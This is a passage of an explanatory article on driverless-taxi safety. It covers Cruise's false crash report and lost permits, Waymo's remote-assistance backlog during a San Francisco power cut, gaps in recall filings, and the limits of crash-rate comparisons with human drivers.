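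The slow loop also failed, because Cruise did not give regulators a full account. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report, which left out the dragging, to a federal investigation. The California State Assembly records that Cruise lost its permits for both driverless service and driverless testing. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

A rule that cars must never move after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would cause other harm. A stationary car can block an ambulance or leave its passengers exposed to fast traffic. The right fallback depends on information that a collision may have made harder to get, such as whether someone is under the car. A person watching remotely could help, but only if the cameras still show enough of the scene and the car waits for an answer.

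#### Many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote assistance for confirmation. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

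Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 12 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 24 a minute. If a fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. Now suppose a power cut causes 600 cars to send one request each over ten minutes, or 60 a minute. After ten minutes, the agents have answered 240 requests and 360 cars are still waiting. The last car waits 15 minutes.

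Doubling the number of agents would cut that longest wait to 2.5 minutes. Actual waits could be longer than calculated, because each stationary car may block others, which then need help too. Basing staff numbers on an ordinary day means assuming that cars get into difficulty independently. That assumption fails in a power cut, which can stop many cars at once, just as fog can make duplicated networks fail together.

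Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the demand for help instead of adding staff to provide it. It also removes a human check, so it is safer only if the cars handle dark signals well on their own.

Like Waymo's cars, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu have stopped in large numbers. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred stopped abruptly in traffic in spring 2026.

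California's newer rules address part of the problem by requiring operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and letting officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car waiting for remote assistance in a blocked street may be unable to leave in time, even if the operator answers promptly.

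### Learned or hand-written?

Public filings seldom show whether a learned or a hand-written component failed. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and the descriptions elsewhere on the forms give only hints. Developers often use neural networks to predict what other road users will do, but Waymo did not disclose what kind of prediction method it changed in August 2025. A system could give a construction zone too little priority because an engineer chose a bad setting or because a network learned the wrong priority from examples.

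How much a fix can be trusted depends partly on which kind of component failed, because retraining a neural network can disturb behaviour that used to work. Without knowing which kind failed, outsiders also cannot judge whether repeated failures come from a weakness of neural networks or from ordinary design mistakes.

The filings also omit how often the cars responded correctly to stopped school buses, so the twelve citations don't show how high the failure rate is.

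### Crash rates and miles driven

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than these cases suggest. In November 2026 the company claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo paid for much of the research behind such claims. Its researchers led a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in 2025, that covered 56.7 million miles. They reported that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. An earlier study came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which supplied data on human drivers' insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

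Chance could have made a count of only two claims unusually low. But the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of claims is about seven, which is more than 70 per cent below the human figure. Company funding is a reason to check how the comparison drivers and roads were chosen, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

NPR points to outside analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that agree with Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. (NPR discloses that Google is one of its financial supporters.) The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

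Raw crash counts, by contrast, can make a company look more dangerous than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California that year. Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. The count also does not show who caused the crashes.

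Comparisons with human drivers have limits. Waymo can pull its cars from storms and freeways, while many people keep driving, so part of any advantage may come from avoiding difficult conditions. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be a harder standard to beat.

More importantly, crash rates miss most of the failures described above. The 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks, roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at the fleet's usual pace, and none involved a collision. Waymo also reported no collisions from the closed-lane entries in October and November. Such failures would raise a crash rate only if a car hit someone, such as a child or a road worker.

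Deaths are even rarer. If Waymo had kept adding 2 million miles a week after July 2025, it would have reached about 240 million miles by late November 2026. The true total is probably higher because the fleet has grown. At the human death rate that RAND used, 240 million miles of driving would result in between two and three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.
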